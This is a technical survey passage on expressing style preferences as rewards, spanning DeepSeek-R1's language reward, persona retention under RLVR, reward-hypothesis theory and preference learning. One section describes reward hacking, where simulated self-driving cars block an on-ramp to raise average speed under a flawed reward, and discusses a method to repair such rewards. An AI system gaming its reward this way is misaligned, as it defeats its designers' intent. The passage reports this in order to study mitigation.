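DeepSeek-AI's first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was rewarded equally for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between two markers. The company placed no other limits on how the model reasoned because it suspected that human reasoning patterns might hold the model back. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single solution. The company links the switching to the starting model, whose training text was mostly in those two languages.

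For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use, the developers first trained the model on thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning. They then added a language-consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

If 900 of 1,000 words are in the target language, the model receives a reward of 0.9, which the developers added to the rest of the reward. Apart from the format reward, a correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one earns at most 1, so a wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one by using more of the target language. But the model can still raise its average reward by giving up one percentage point of accuracy for two points of consistency.

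The new term matters most when all the answers in a group are correct. Suppose all 16 are right, and the language share is 0.97 in eight of them and 0.99 in the rest. The mean is 0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1. These are as large as the advantages for right and wrong answers in the earlier example. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a slight difference in style can have a strong effect when the answers don't differ in correctness.

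DeepSeek-AI measured the effect of the language reward by training a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reports that language consistency gradually declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. Performance in mathematics was comparable, but the reward slightly lowered performance on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The supplement shows these results as training curves and doesn't give a number for the loss. DeepSeek-AI accepted this loss in exchange for more readable reasoning.

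This is good evidence that reinforcement learning for correct answers can erode a style that people want, since the same model became less consistent as training went on. The cause is less clear. Some ideas may be easier to work out in a mixture of languages, which would explain the loss on coding. Or the language may have drifted because no reward kept it consistent. The mathematics result fits the second explanation better, but one small model is not enough to decide between them.

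### Staying in character

A persona is a role that a prompt assigns to a model, such as a carpenter or a kindergarten child. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh et al., 2026) examines whether RLVR makes models worse at staying in a persona. It first compares two public models, Qwen3-32B, which was trained with RLVR, and Llama 3.1 8B, which was not. Both solved the same mathematics problems in the role of a kindergartener. A language model judge rated Llama more childlike in 50.2% of pairs and Qwen more childlike in 33.0%, with the rest tied. But the models also came from different companies and differed fourfold in size, so RLVR is only one of several possible reasons for the result.

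The researchers' second experiment controlled for those differences. They trained several copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same school mathematics problems, GSM8K, with matched training budgets. They measured accuracy under 16 personas on MATH500, a harder set of problems. They also used PersonaGym, a role-playing test in which two language models rated the answers. Its persona-consistency score measures whether a model maintains its assigned identity, and its linguistic-habits score covers tone, jargon and manner of speaking.

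| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy with the worst persona | Persona consistency | Linguistic habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.5% | 28.6% | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.6% | 30.3% | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| RLVR | 46.8% | 34.0% | 3.06 | 2.13 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 47.1% | 41.0% | 3.41 | 2.44 |

RLVR made the model more accurate but lowered both of these role-playing scores, though persona consistency fell only slightly. All the individual PersonaGym scores match multiples of 1/32 after rounding, which would be expected if each score averaged two judges' ratings of 16 personas. If so, the 32 consistency ratings fell by four points in total, and changing a few of them could reverse the drop. The ratings for linguistic habits fell by ten points in total, which is harder to dismiss as noise. Scores on PersonaGym's three other measures, which include the choice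 of actions and the avoidance of toxic language, rose under RLVR.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate worked solutions, reduced persona consistency much more than RLVR did. Training narrowly on mathematics problems can therefore weaken role-playing even without a reward, which makes it harder to attribute the loss to the verifier. RLVR did worse than supervised fine-tuning only on linguistic habits.

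Oh and colleagues explain how a reward for correct answers could change style at all. Some styles lead to right answers more often than others, so rewarding right answers also favours the styles that come with them. In their simplified model, the frequency of a style $s$ on problem $x$ after ideal training is

$$\pi^*(s\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)\,\big[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s,x)\big]$$

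where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)$ is how often the starting model uses the style, $\mu(s,x)$ is its chance of a correct answer in that style, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The bracket comes from multiplying the probability of every correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaving the wrong ones alone.

Suppose a model uses a textbook style and a childlike style equally often, and answers correctly 90% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. The bracket for the textbook style is at most 1.5 times the bracket for the childlike style, however weak the KL penalty is, so the shares end no further apart than 60% and 40%. If the two styles were equally accurate, their shares would not change. A style that never produced a right answer would almost disappear as $\beta$ approached zero. The formula therefore predicts a fairly mild loss for any style in which the model can still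 do the mathematics. Real training can depart from this ideal, and the researchers acknowledge that style and reasoning are more closely linked than their model assumes.

The remedy, PerMix-RLVR, changes only the prompts. Each training problem comes with a persona drawn at random from a varied pool, and the reward still depends only on the final answer. The model practises solving problems in character, and the KL penalty compares it with the starting model given the same persona. On personas not used in training, the model scored 3.41 for consistency, above the starting model's 3.19, but linguistic habits only returned to their original level. The remedy also raised accuracy with the worst persona from 34.0% to 41.0%, so an unsuitable persona did less harm to the model's mathematics.

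The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on solutions that another language model had rewritten to suit each persona. Consistency was nearly as high, at 3.31, but average accuracy on MATH500 fell to 37.4%. At least in this experiment, practising the task in character worked better than copying the rewritten solutions.

A developer could try the same with code by putting each project's rules into the prompt during RLVR, but it might work less well. The Llama model could already play a role fairly well when asked, so training mainly had to preserve that ability. The coding agents broke about a third of the applicable rules even when given a list of them, and a reward for passing tests does not reward following the rest.

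## Whether a style preference can be written as a reward

DeepSeek-AI could reward a model for keeping to one language because a program can count words. Most style preferences have no such formula yet. The assumption that a designer could find one with enough effort is a special case of the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. He proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward.

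According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether a style preference can be written as a reward depends on what counts as a goal. It also depends on what the reward can take into account. A score for a complete recording of a run can express nearly any preference about that run. But standard algorithms add up rewards for single steps, and each reward depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call this a Markov reward, and most of the known limits on what a reward can express concern this kind.

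### One number or several

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) suggested that intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill, can arise from maximising reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts and remember where it hid them. This is a bolder claim than Sutton's, which concerns the goals that a reward can represent. They were also optimistic about Sutton's claim, writing that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. People can also supply the number themselves, for example with a thumbs-up, when they cannot define what they want but recognise it on sight.

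In their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accepted that reward could produce some of these abilities but objected to making it a single number. They prefer a vector with a separate reward for each objective, such as one for the task and one for style. Adding these rewards together with fixed weights can rule out some good compromises, because no choice of weights makes them the best option. A weighted sum also cannot reproduce a lexicographic order, in which style only breaks ties between policies that do the task equally well. Whatever weight the task gets, a large gain in style will outweigh a small enough loss of task return.

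*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, made a similar case, and a commenter asked whether this was just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. A formula can always combine the task and style totals into one number, but standard algorithms need that number to be a sum of rewards for single steps. The smaller of the two totals, for instance, is a valid score, but in general no single-step reward ranks policies the same way. The commenter liked separate rewards for other reasons: people can inspect them and can change the balance while the system is running. A passenger who usually wants a gentle ride, for example, may prefer a faster one when late for a train.

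### When the hypothesis holds

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what Sutton's hypothesis requires. It describes a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories, such as an even chance of a smooth ride or a fast one. It proves that a single-step reward can match such preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

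| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are comparable, even if only as equally good | Someone cannot rank a graceful robot against a respectful one, and does not find them equal either |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a circle | Someone prefers gait A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option does not change their order | Someone wants as much style as possible above a minimum task return |
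| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one | Someone accepts no risk of hot tea in the face, however small, for a smoother delivery |
| Temporal indifference | An earlier step does not change which continuation is better | Someone wants the robot to repeat its earlier choice, whatever that was |

The first condition excludes some human values. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up goals whose values cannot be compared or put on a common scale.

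Economists have long used the first four conditions, which guarantee that a numerical utility $u$ can represent the preferences between whole histories. A designer could then reward each step with the change in utility that it brings, but calculating this might require a memory of everything that had happened so far. The fifth condition removes the need for memory. If $t$ is one step and $h$ is what follows, the utility becomes

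$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, is a discount that may vary from step to step. The step adds a fixed amount and may shrink the value of what follows, but it can never make the worse continuation the better one. Many style preferences need just such a reversal.

### Why consistency does not fit

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways a designer could describe a task to a learning agent: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of individual runs. They proved that, for each one, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which.

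A smaller version is enough to show the problem. An agent visits two states in turn and chooses left ($L$) or right ($R$) in each. People want it to be consistent, so $LL$ and $RR$ are good while $LR$ and $RL$ are bad. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards in the two states, and $G$ the return. The two consistent policies together earn

$$G(LL)+G(RR)=r_1(L)+\gamma r_2(L)+r_1(R)+\gamma r_2(R)$$

and the two inconsistent ones together earn

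$$G(LR)+G(RL)=r_1(L)+\gamma r_2(R)+r_1(R)+\gamma r_2(L)$$

Both lines contain the same four terms, so the totals are equal. If each consistent policy earned more than each inconsistent one, the first total would be larger. Therefore, no choice of rewards can rank both consistent policies above the inconsistent ones. Abel and colleagues prove the same result for the opposite case, in which people want a different choice in each state.

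A designer might avoid the problem by rewarding one side. If left earns 1 in both states and there is no discount, $LL$ earns 2, the inconsistent policies earn 1 each, and $RR$ earns 0. Training should then produce a consistent agent. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. But suppose that an obstacle blocks the left side in the first state. The agent can now choose only between $RL$, which earns 1, and $RR$, which earns 0, so it switches sides. It was consistent before the obstacle appeared only because it had learned to prefer left.

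To see how often such cases arise, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets at each setting with an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. Random tasks are weak evidence of how often real preferences can't be written as a reward, but the trend is relevant to style because a preference like "Do it any way you like, but stick to it" accepts very different policies.

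### Adding a memory

A reward can express this preference if the state includes the agent's previous choice. The second state then splits into two, one for an agent that went left and one for an agent that went right. The designer can give a reward of 1 for repeating the choice and 0 for everything else. $LL$ and $RR$ each earn $\gamma$, while $LR$ and $RL$ earn nothing. If the left side is blocked at the start, the agent goes right twice.

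Much of what people call style can be judged only over a stretch of behaviour. A footstep is early or late only in relation to the steps before it. Two ways of naming variables may be equally readable, but a file that alternates between them is annoying to work on. A game character's greeting may be charming the first time and tiresome the fifth. Even the smoothness term for the lunar robot compares each command with the previous one, so it requires a record of the previous command.

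Keeping the full history quickly becomes impractical. A robot that can move in four directions has over a million possible histories after ten moves. Usually a short summary is enough, such as the last choice, the time since the last footfall, or a list of recent greetings. Skalse and Abate mention a more general device, the reward machine, which is a small automaton that tracks relevant events and adjusts the reward accordingly.

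Style preferences are easier to write as rewards for language models, because the whole answer counts as one action and the reward can depend on all of it. DeepSeek-AI could therefore score the language of an entire chain of reasoning without adding any memory. Habits that run across conversations are harder to reward, because the reward for one answer doesn't reflect how the model opened its previous hundred answers.

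Memory also does not fully solve the problem of variety. If three greetings all earn the highest reward, an agent that always uses the same one earns it too. Rewarding the agent for not repeating its previous greeting prevents this, but a fixed rotation of the three would still earn full reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no Markov reward can make the only optimal policy. Real unpredictability requires adding something to the objective besides reward. The KL penalty in RLHF can have this effect if the starting model's answers were varied.

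### Turning labelled windows into a reward

Petitbois and colleagues faced the same problem with their style labels, which describe short windows of behaviour. Ideally, they would maximise the discounted number of steps that carry the target label $z$, but this reward is not Markov. The window includes later steps as well as earlier ones, so the label isn't yet determined when the agent acts. Adding enough context to the state would solve this in principle, but they chose an approximation.

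They first replace the label with a probability: given this state and this action, how likely is the surrounding window to have the right label? The answer depends on what the policy does before and after, and the policy keeps changing during training. They therefore estimate the probability once, from recorded behaviour:

$$r(s,a,z)=p_{\mathcal D}(z\mid s,a)$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of recordings. The reward is the predicted probability that a recorded step with state $s$ and action $a$ lies at the centre of a window labelled $z$. They compared several predictors and kept a very simple one, which gives a recorded step 1 if its label matches the target and 0 if not. The average of these values over similar steps approximates the same probability. They use this ordinary single-step reward to train for style first and task return second.

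The approximation can lose the information that a window was meant to capture. Suppose there are 100 recordings of the two-state agent: 45 of $LL$, 45 of $RR$, and five each of $LR$ and $RL$. A recording is labeled "consistent" if its two choices match. Of the 50 recordings that go left in the first state, 45 are consistent, so going left there earns a reward of 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.9 for going right there, and for both choices in the second state. All four policies therefore earn the same return, although two are always consistent and the other two never are. This happens because the predicted rewards reflect how often the recorded agents were consistent, rather than whether the new agent's two choices match.

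Petitbois and colleagues checked for a gap of this kind by scoring the trained policies with the real window labels. On the harder of two humanoid tasks, 83.5% of steps carried the target label, compared with 47.1% for a policy that imitated the recordings with the style as an extra input. On a simulated two-legged runner, the figure was about 78%. These are good results, but the styles were mostly speeds, heights and angles, which can largely be judged from a single moment, so the results are much weaker evidence that the approximation would work for rhythm or consistency.

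### Minimums, priorities and risk

Other preferences can't be written as a reward because of how people want to combine style with the task. Skalse and Abate proved that if a single Markov reward ranks policies the same way as some rule for combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes a lexicographic order. It also excludes judging a policy by its worst score, counting how many targets it meets, and requiring it to keep a minimum task return while its style improves.

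An example adapted from Bowling and colleagues shows why a minimum level of task performance cannot be written as a reward. A delivery arm must be on time in at least 90% of runs and should otherwise be as smooth as possible.

| Policy | On time | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 5 |
| B | 85% | 9 |
| C | 100% | 1 |
| Half A, half C | 96% | 3 |
| Half B, half C | 92.5% | 5 |

A is better than B because B is late too often. But if each is mixed equally with C, both mixtures meet the minimum, and the one with B is better because it is smoother. This reversal breaks the independence condition. A weighted sum can't produce it, because adding the same half of C changes both scores by the same amount.

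Skalse and Abate's standard is demanding because it requires the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. A weighted sum might misplace many bad policies and still rank the best one first. They argue that the order of the other policies matters because training on a complex problem rarely finds the best one. That is reasonable, but a reward only needs to rank correctly the policies that training actually produces. They leave open how much an imperfect weighted sum would harm the results in practice.

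Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Suppose one car earns 5 points for comfort on every trip, and another earns 11 on half its trips and 0 on the rest. Many passengers would choose the first car, but the second has the higher average, 5.5. Economists would model this caution by taking, for example, the square root of each trip's total, which gives the first car 2.24 and the second an average of 1.66. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can reproduce such a function of the total for every possible run, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, as it almost always is.

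Adding information to the state can reconcile this with the claim by Silver and colleagues that a scalar reward can represent aversion to risk. A designer can store the running total of comfort in the state, give no reward during the trip, and give the square root of the total as the reward at the end. The reward is still a single number, but it now depends on a record of the whole trip.

Some courtesies depend on what could happen rather than on what does. For example, a considerate driver leaves a gap that another car could use, whether or not one does. Skalse and Abate call such aims modal, and give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the start. In any one known environment, some ordinary reward expresses the aim. But what is possible differs between environments, so no single reward expresses the aim in all of them unless the aim doesn't really depend on what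 is possible.

Several rewards with a minimum for each can sometimes do what one reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards can pick it out. For the two-state agent, two rewards are enough. One gives −1 for going left in the first state and +1 for going left in the second, and the other does the opposite. Without a discount, $LL$ and $RR$ total 0 on both, while each inconsistent policy totals −1 on one of them. Requiring at least −0.5 on both therefore admits only the consistent policies, with no memory. The restriction to deterministic policies is important because an agent that tosses a coin in each state averages 0 on both rewards and passes, although half its runs are inconsistent.

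### Matching the preference to the objective

A rough test is how much footage a person would need to judge the style. If a single frame is enough, a plain reward will usually work. If it takes a clip, the reward has to depend on earlier steps as well as the current one. If it takes many clips, because the preference concerns an average or a spread of behaviour, the objective probably needs a different form. A strict priority between task and style also needs a different form of objective, even when each is easy to score separately.

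| Preference | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Keep away from walls; hold the cup upright | A plain reward |
| Write the whole answer in one language | A plain reward, if the answer counts as one action |
| Move smoothly; keep an even rhythm; stick to one convention | A reward with a short memory |
| Be reliably comfortable, even at a lower average | A reward with a running total |
| Be unpredictable | An extra term that favours randomness |
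| Be as stylish as possible above a minimum average task return | A task floor |
| Use style only to break ties | A lexicographic order |

Small differences in wording can move a preference from one row to another. "Take no more than 15 seconds on average" sets a task floor. "Finish each delivery within 15 seconds" applies to each run, so a designer can score it by adding a clock to the state and penalizing late finishes. But if even a tiny chance of lateness is unacceptable, no finite penalty is large enough, and the limit has to be a constraint.

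## Learning style preferences from people's judgments

A designer may not know how to write a reward that expresses a preference, even when such a reward exists. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead fits a reward to people's choices between short clips of behaviour, much as RLHF does with written answers.

### From choices to a reward

The usual method relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A reward model predicts a reward for each step of a clip, and $\hat R(\tau)$ is the sum of its predictions over clip $\tau$. The chance that a person prefers clip $\tau_1$ to clip $\tau_2$ is then

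$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_1)}+e^{\hat R(\tau_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\tau_1)-\hat R(\tau_2))}}$$

Suppose the model gives a smooth clip of the cup-carrying arm a total of 3 and a jerky clip a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that someone picks the smooth clip is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Training adjusts the model to make people's choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 judges picked the smooth clip, a difference of 1 is the best fit. If 88 did, training would widen the difference to about 2. If all 100 did, the difference would keep growing until something else stopped it, which is one way such models overfit.

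The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. Comparisons therefore show which clip is better, but not whether either is acceptable.

Christiano and colleagues brought this method to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They trained several reward models at once and asked people to judge the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions were least certain. The policy trained on the predicted reward and produced new clips, some of which people then judged. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (2022), Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati say this method takes hundreds of choices per task.

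The formula also assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. It describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a crash is likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty and the second contains a small one, so the first has the higher total reward, but most people would probably choose the second.

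Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible driving:

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big[R(\tau)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the true reward within the clip, and $V^*(s)$ is the best return still available from state $s$. This version applies when actions have predictable results. Suppose the reward is −5 for a scrape and −100 for a crash. The car heading for the wall could have earned 0 and now faces −100, so its regret is 100. The other car could do no better than −5, and it got −5, so its regret is 0.

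In Knox and colleagues' study of a simple grid world, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. Policies trained with the regret model also tended to match people's aims better. But the model relies on judges recognising good decisions, which non-experts may fail to do in an unfamiliar task.

### Did the judge like the style or the result?

Suppose a person compares two clips of a robot arm and prefers the one in which it moves smoothly and delivers the cup to the one in which it moves jerkily and drops the cup. The person may have liked the smoothness, the delivery or both. If the smooth clips in the data are always the successful ones, a reward model that counts only smoothness fits the person's choices as well as one that counts only delivery. The two models give different rewards when the policy moves smoothly but fails, for example by carrying the cup past the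 table without letting go.

Ending the clips before the delivery removes only part of the problem. If Knox and colleagues are right, judges will guess how the run ends and rate it accordingly.

A better remedy is to compare runs that do the task equally well, roughly as the Microsoft team did with its wall-scraping agent. When both clips earn the same task return, people can choose between them only by style. But these pairs include no failed runs, so a reward model trained on them may give failures arbitrary scores. The pairs also don't show how much success a person would give up for a nicer style. The task reward therefore has to cover failures, and someone has to choose how to weight it against the style reward.

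### Starting from a task reward

Engineers often already have a usable task reward, and it would be wasteful to have people teach it again through their choices. In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) first train a policy that is optimal for a baseline reward designers write in advance, then ask people to compare pairs of runs. The baseline narrows the range of policies, so people answer questions only where their view matters most. The researchers use the answers to fit a second reward and look for policies on the Pareto front between the baseline and what people prefer. They used preferences from a user study to train a policy for social navigation, in which a robot has to move around people.

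This order of work suits style well because judges don't have to use their early choices to teach the robot not to walk into people. But if every run they see comes from policies close to the baseline optimum, they may never see a style they would have loved.

A known reward can also go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction $g$ to it:

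$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{given}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the action. Suppose the given reward puts the jerky arm 2 points ahead because it is faster, but 73% of judges still choose the smooth one. The smooth arm must come out 1 point ahead in total, so the correction has to favour it by 3. The task reward accounts for its own part of the choice, and the correction picks up what is left. This works only if a point of the given reward matters as much to the judges as the formula assumes. If they care half as much about speed as the designer did, some of that difference will end up in $g$ as though it were a matter of style.

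Many corrections would fit the same choices, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two rules. When the given reward already ranks a pair as the person does, the correction should stay near zero for both runs. When the reward ranks them the wrong way round, the correction should leave the preferred run alone and lower the score of the rejected one. The second rule is based on the fact that handwritten rewards often give too much credit to behaviour the designer did not foresee. It is better suited to stopping a robot from taking an ugly shortcut than to giving it a more appealing style. Both rules weaken during training, so the correction can eventually raise scores too.

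In each round, the method compares runs of the policy trained on the current reward with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The researchers tested it on four simulated problems, each with a given reward that led to bad behaviour. In one, self-driving cars were rewarded for the average speed on a motorway, so they blocked the on-ramp and kept other vehicles from joining. In another, a pandemic policy kept strict lockdowns even when infections were low, because the reward left out the political damage they caused.

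After two rounds of correction, the method did better than every alternative on three of the problems and equalled ordinary RLHF on the traffic problem. By the end it matched or beat all the alternatives on every problem, and its policies outperformed the reference policies they had learned from. The method matched or beat the others even when its reference policy had random weights. On one problem, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again.

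The judges in these tests were simulated by a program that chose between runs according to the true reward, with some randomness. The results are good evidence that a correction takes fewer judgments to learn than a whole reward. They are weaker evidence about learning people's style preferences, since a person might react to the most irritating second of a run rather than to the run as a whole.

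### A preference that costs reward

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, do without the Bradley–Terry formula. Their method, SARA, starts from one set of runs that people liked and another that they didn't, with no need for pairs. A network learns to turn runs into short lists of numbers, so that groups of liked runs end up close together and far from the disliked ones. The style reward at step $t$ is

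$$r_t=\cos(z_t,z^*)$$

where $z_t$ describes the run so far and $z^*$ describes the liked runs as a whole. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because $z_t$ covers everything up to step $t$, this reward can in principle respond to rhythm or direction, which a reward for single steps cannot.

One experiment with SARA uses a simulated arm that has to reach a target. The researchers imagined a person who always wants the arm to swing counterclockwise, perhaps because something blocks the other side. The liked runs all went counterclockwise to a large, easy target. The disliked runs came from a policy trained only on the task, which swung whichever way was shorter, so some of them also went counterclockwise and looked much like the liked ones. SARA had to identify what the liked runs had in common even though the two sets partly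 overlapped.

The researchers then gave the arm a small target for which the shortest route was clockwise. With the task reward alone, the arm took that route. When they added the SARA reward, it took the longer counterclockwise route and earned less task reward, although none of the liked runs had involved the small target. They do not report how much task reward the arm lost, which would depend on the relative weight of the two rewards.

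This is a clear example of a learned preference overriding the task in a new situation. The detour is right if something blocks the clockwise side and a waste of time if the preference was only a habit, but the runs the judge liked can't show which is true. The experiment is also a toy one, with a simulated judge whose judgments are always consistent.

### Asking for "softer" or "more gently"

Choosing between two clips is a poor way to express a specific complaint. A person who finds a robot's footsteps too loud at night has to keep comparing whole walks until the reward model penalizes noise, whereas asking for softer steps would be quicker.

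Guan and colleagues let people choose how strongly a behaviour shows named attributes, such as the softness of a movement or the size of a step. They first train a network to measure these attributes. The training data again consists of ranked clips, and the formula is still Bradley–Terry, but each ranking compares clips on a single attribute, such as softness. A second network then learns a reward that takes a target strength for each attribute as an input. With the targets set to −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size, for example, a policy that maximises the reward should walk heavily and take long steps.

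The developers do the ranking in advance. The user only watches a run and asks for more or less of some attribute, and the system adjusts the targets and tries again. In four simulated settings with nine attributes in total, roughly 200 labelled clips were enough to learn the attributes, and users could then get the behaviour they wanted with about ten rounds of feedback. One reason so few rounds are enough is that each "more" or "less" can rule out up to half of the remaining range, so ten answers about a single attribute would ideally narrow it to about a thousandth of its original range.

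Narrow questions also help separate success from style. For example, a judge can say that the robot arm that dropped the cup moved more softly than the other. But users can adjust only the qualities that developers thought to name. Someone who dislikes a walking style without knowing why will have to go back to choosing between clips.

Words like "softer" are also vague about the amount. Robledo and colleagues handle this in TacStyle by giving the language model a simple scale to work with. Their robot learns by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the way it handles requests could work with either. A network compresses each demonstration into a single number $z$, and training pushes the gaps between these numbers to match the gaps between the movements:

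$$|z_i-z_j|\approx\beta\,d(\xi_i,\xi_j)$$

where $d$ is the average distance between two demonstrations at matching moments and $\beta$ is a constant that training also sets. People need to label only the two ends of the scale, such as the loosest and the tightest way to fold a shirt.

When a request arrives, the language model reads the two labels and the current setting and picks a new number. Its instructions are to move the setting by 10–20% of the range for "slightly more" and by 30–40% for "much more". If 0 is the loosest fold, 1 is the tightest, and the robot's current setting is 0.4, "slightly tighter" should raise it to between 0.5 and 0.6.

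The researchers tried this on a simulated table-wiping task, with 30 demonstrations at five heights, and on a real arm that helped a person fold a T-shirt, with 15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness. In both, TacStyle came closest to the requested style. A language-conditioned robot, which took the words as a direct input, did about as well when every style in its training data had a label, but it did worst when only the two extremes had labels. The researchers also repeated the request "fold a bit more loosely than before" five times. TacStyle loosened the fold step by step, while the language-conditioned robots soon stopped changing.

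Another language model wrote all these requests, with extra information about the task. Real users may be less clear. "Gently" may also mean something different for a wine glass than for a stain. The single scale also can't represent a request like "firmly but slowly", which needs two scales.

### When a request conflicts with the task

A robot that can follow a personal preference may still fail when the preference interferes with the task. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, built a benchmark of 312 simulated household tasks partly to test this. They used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The preferences included keeping away from a certain object, picking up a mug by its handle, and choosing items to suit a user's profile.

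Without special training, the best model mostly ignored preferences about how to do the task. When users asked for a certain kind of motion, it completed 97.5% of tasks but scored only 24.4 out of 100 for satisfying the request. Training on demonstrations of such preferences raised that score to 85.4, while task success fell to 90%. In rooms with an unfamiliar layout, the score for all preferences together fell from 82.5 to 28.4, partly because the robot failed at most of the tasks there and a failed task counts as zero for the preference.

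Li and colleagues then combined tasks with preferences that conflicted with them. An example would be an instruction to put a pan on the stove while keeping away from the stove.

| Outcome of a conflict between task and preference | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Did the task and broke the preference | 33.3% |
| Followed the preference and failed the task | 29.2% |
| Did neither | 37.5% |

The most common result was one that nobody would want. The benchmark's rules put the task first, but the model showed no clear tendency to do so. The percentages are consistent with as few as 24 trials, in which case the task would have come out ahead by a single trial. The model also succeeded in only half of the comparable trials without a conflict, so some of the failures probably reflect limited ability.

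When two preferences contradicted each other, the researchers counted satisfying either one as enough. The average preference score still dropped from 63.4 to 47.8, and neither preference clearly prevailed. A human helper given such instructions would probably ask which preference mattered more. The benchmark does not test whether a robot notices a conflict or asks about it. This seems the more useful skill, since the right priority varies between requests.

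### Mistakes and real disagreement

The discussion so far has assumed that people's judgments are correct. Rajaram and colleagues cite studies in which about 25% of labellers' judgments disagreed, and they give 5–38% as a realistic range for error rates. To test the effect of errors, they randomly reversed 20% of the clear choices people had made between clips of simulated robots. The table shows how policies trained for a one-legged hopping robot scored on the true task reward. Preference Transformer fits a Bradley–Terry reward, and DPPO trains the policy on predicted preferences without learning a reward.

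| Method | Mixed-quality data, original | Mixed-quality data, 20% reversed | Expert data, original | Expert data, 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 74.5 | 49.8 | 89.6 | 68.1 |
| DPPO | 69.0 | 68.7 | 108.1 | 28.9 |
| SARA | 84.7 | 82.9 | 80.5 | 85.2 |

SARA was far steadier, probably because it learns what the liked runs have in common, which a few mislabeled runs don't change much. But DPPO did much better on the original expert data. Scores also varied widely between runs, which may be why SARA appears to improve on the expert data when a fifth of the labels are wrong.

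Random errors do relatively little harm. If everyone prefers the smooth arm but one choice in five is a slip, the judgments split 80 to 20, and the fitted difference is $\ln(80/20)$, about 1.4, so the smooth arm still comes out ahead. Judges can also share a bias, for example toward an impressive surface feature, and collecting more judgments does not correct it.

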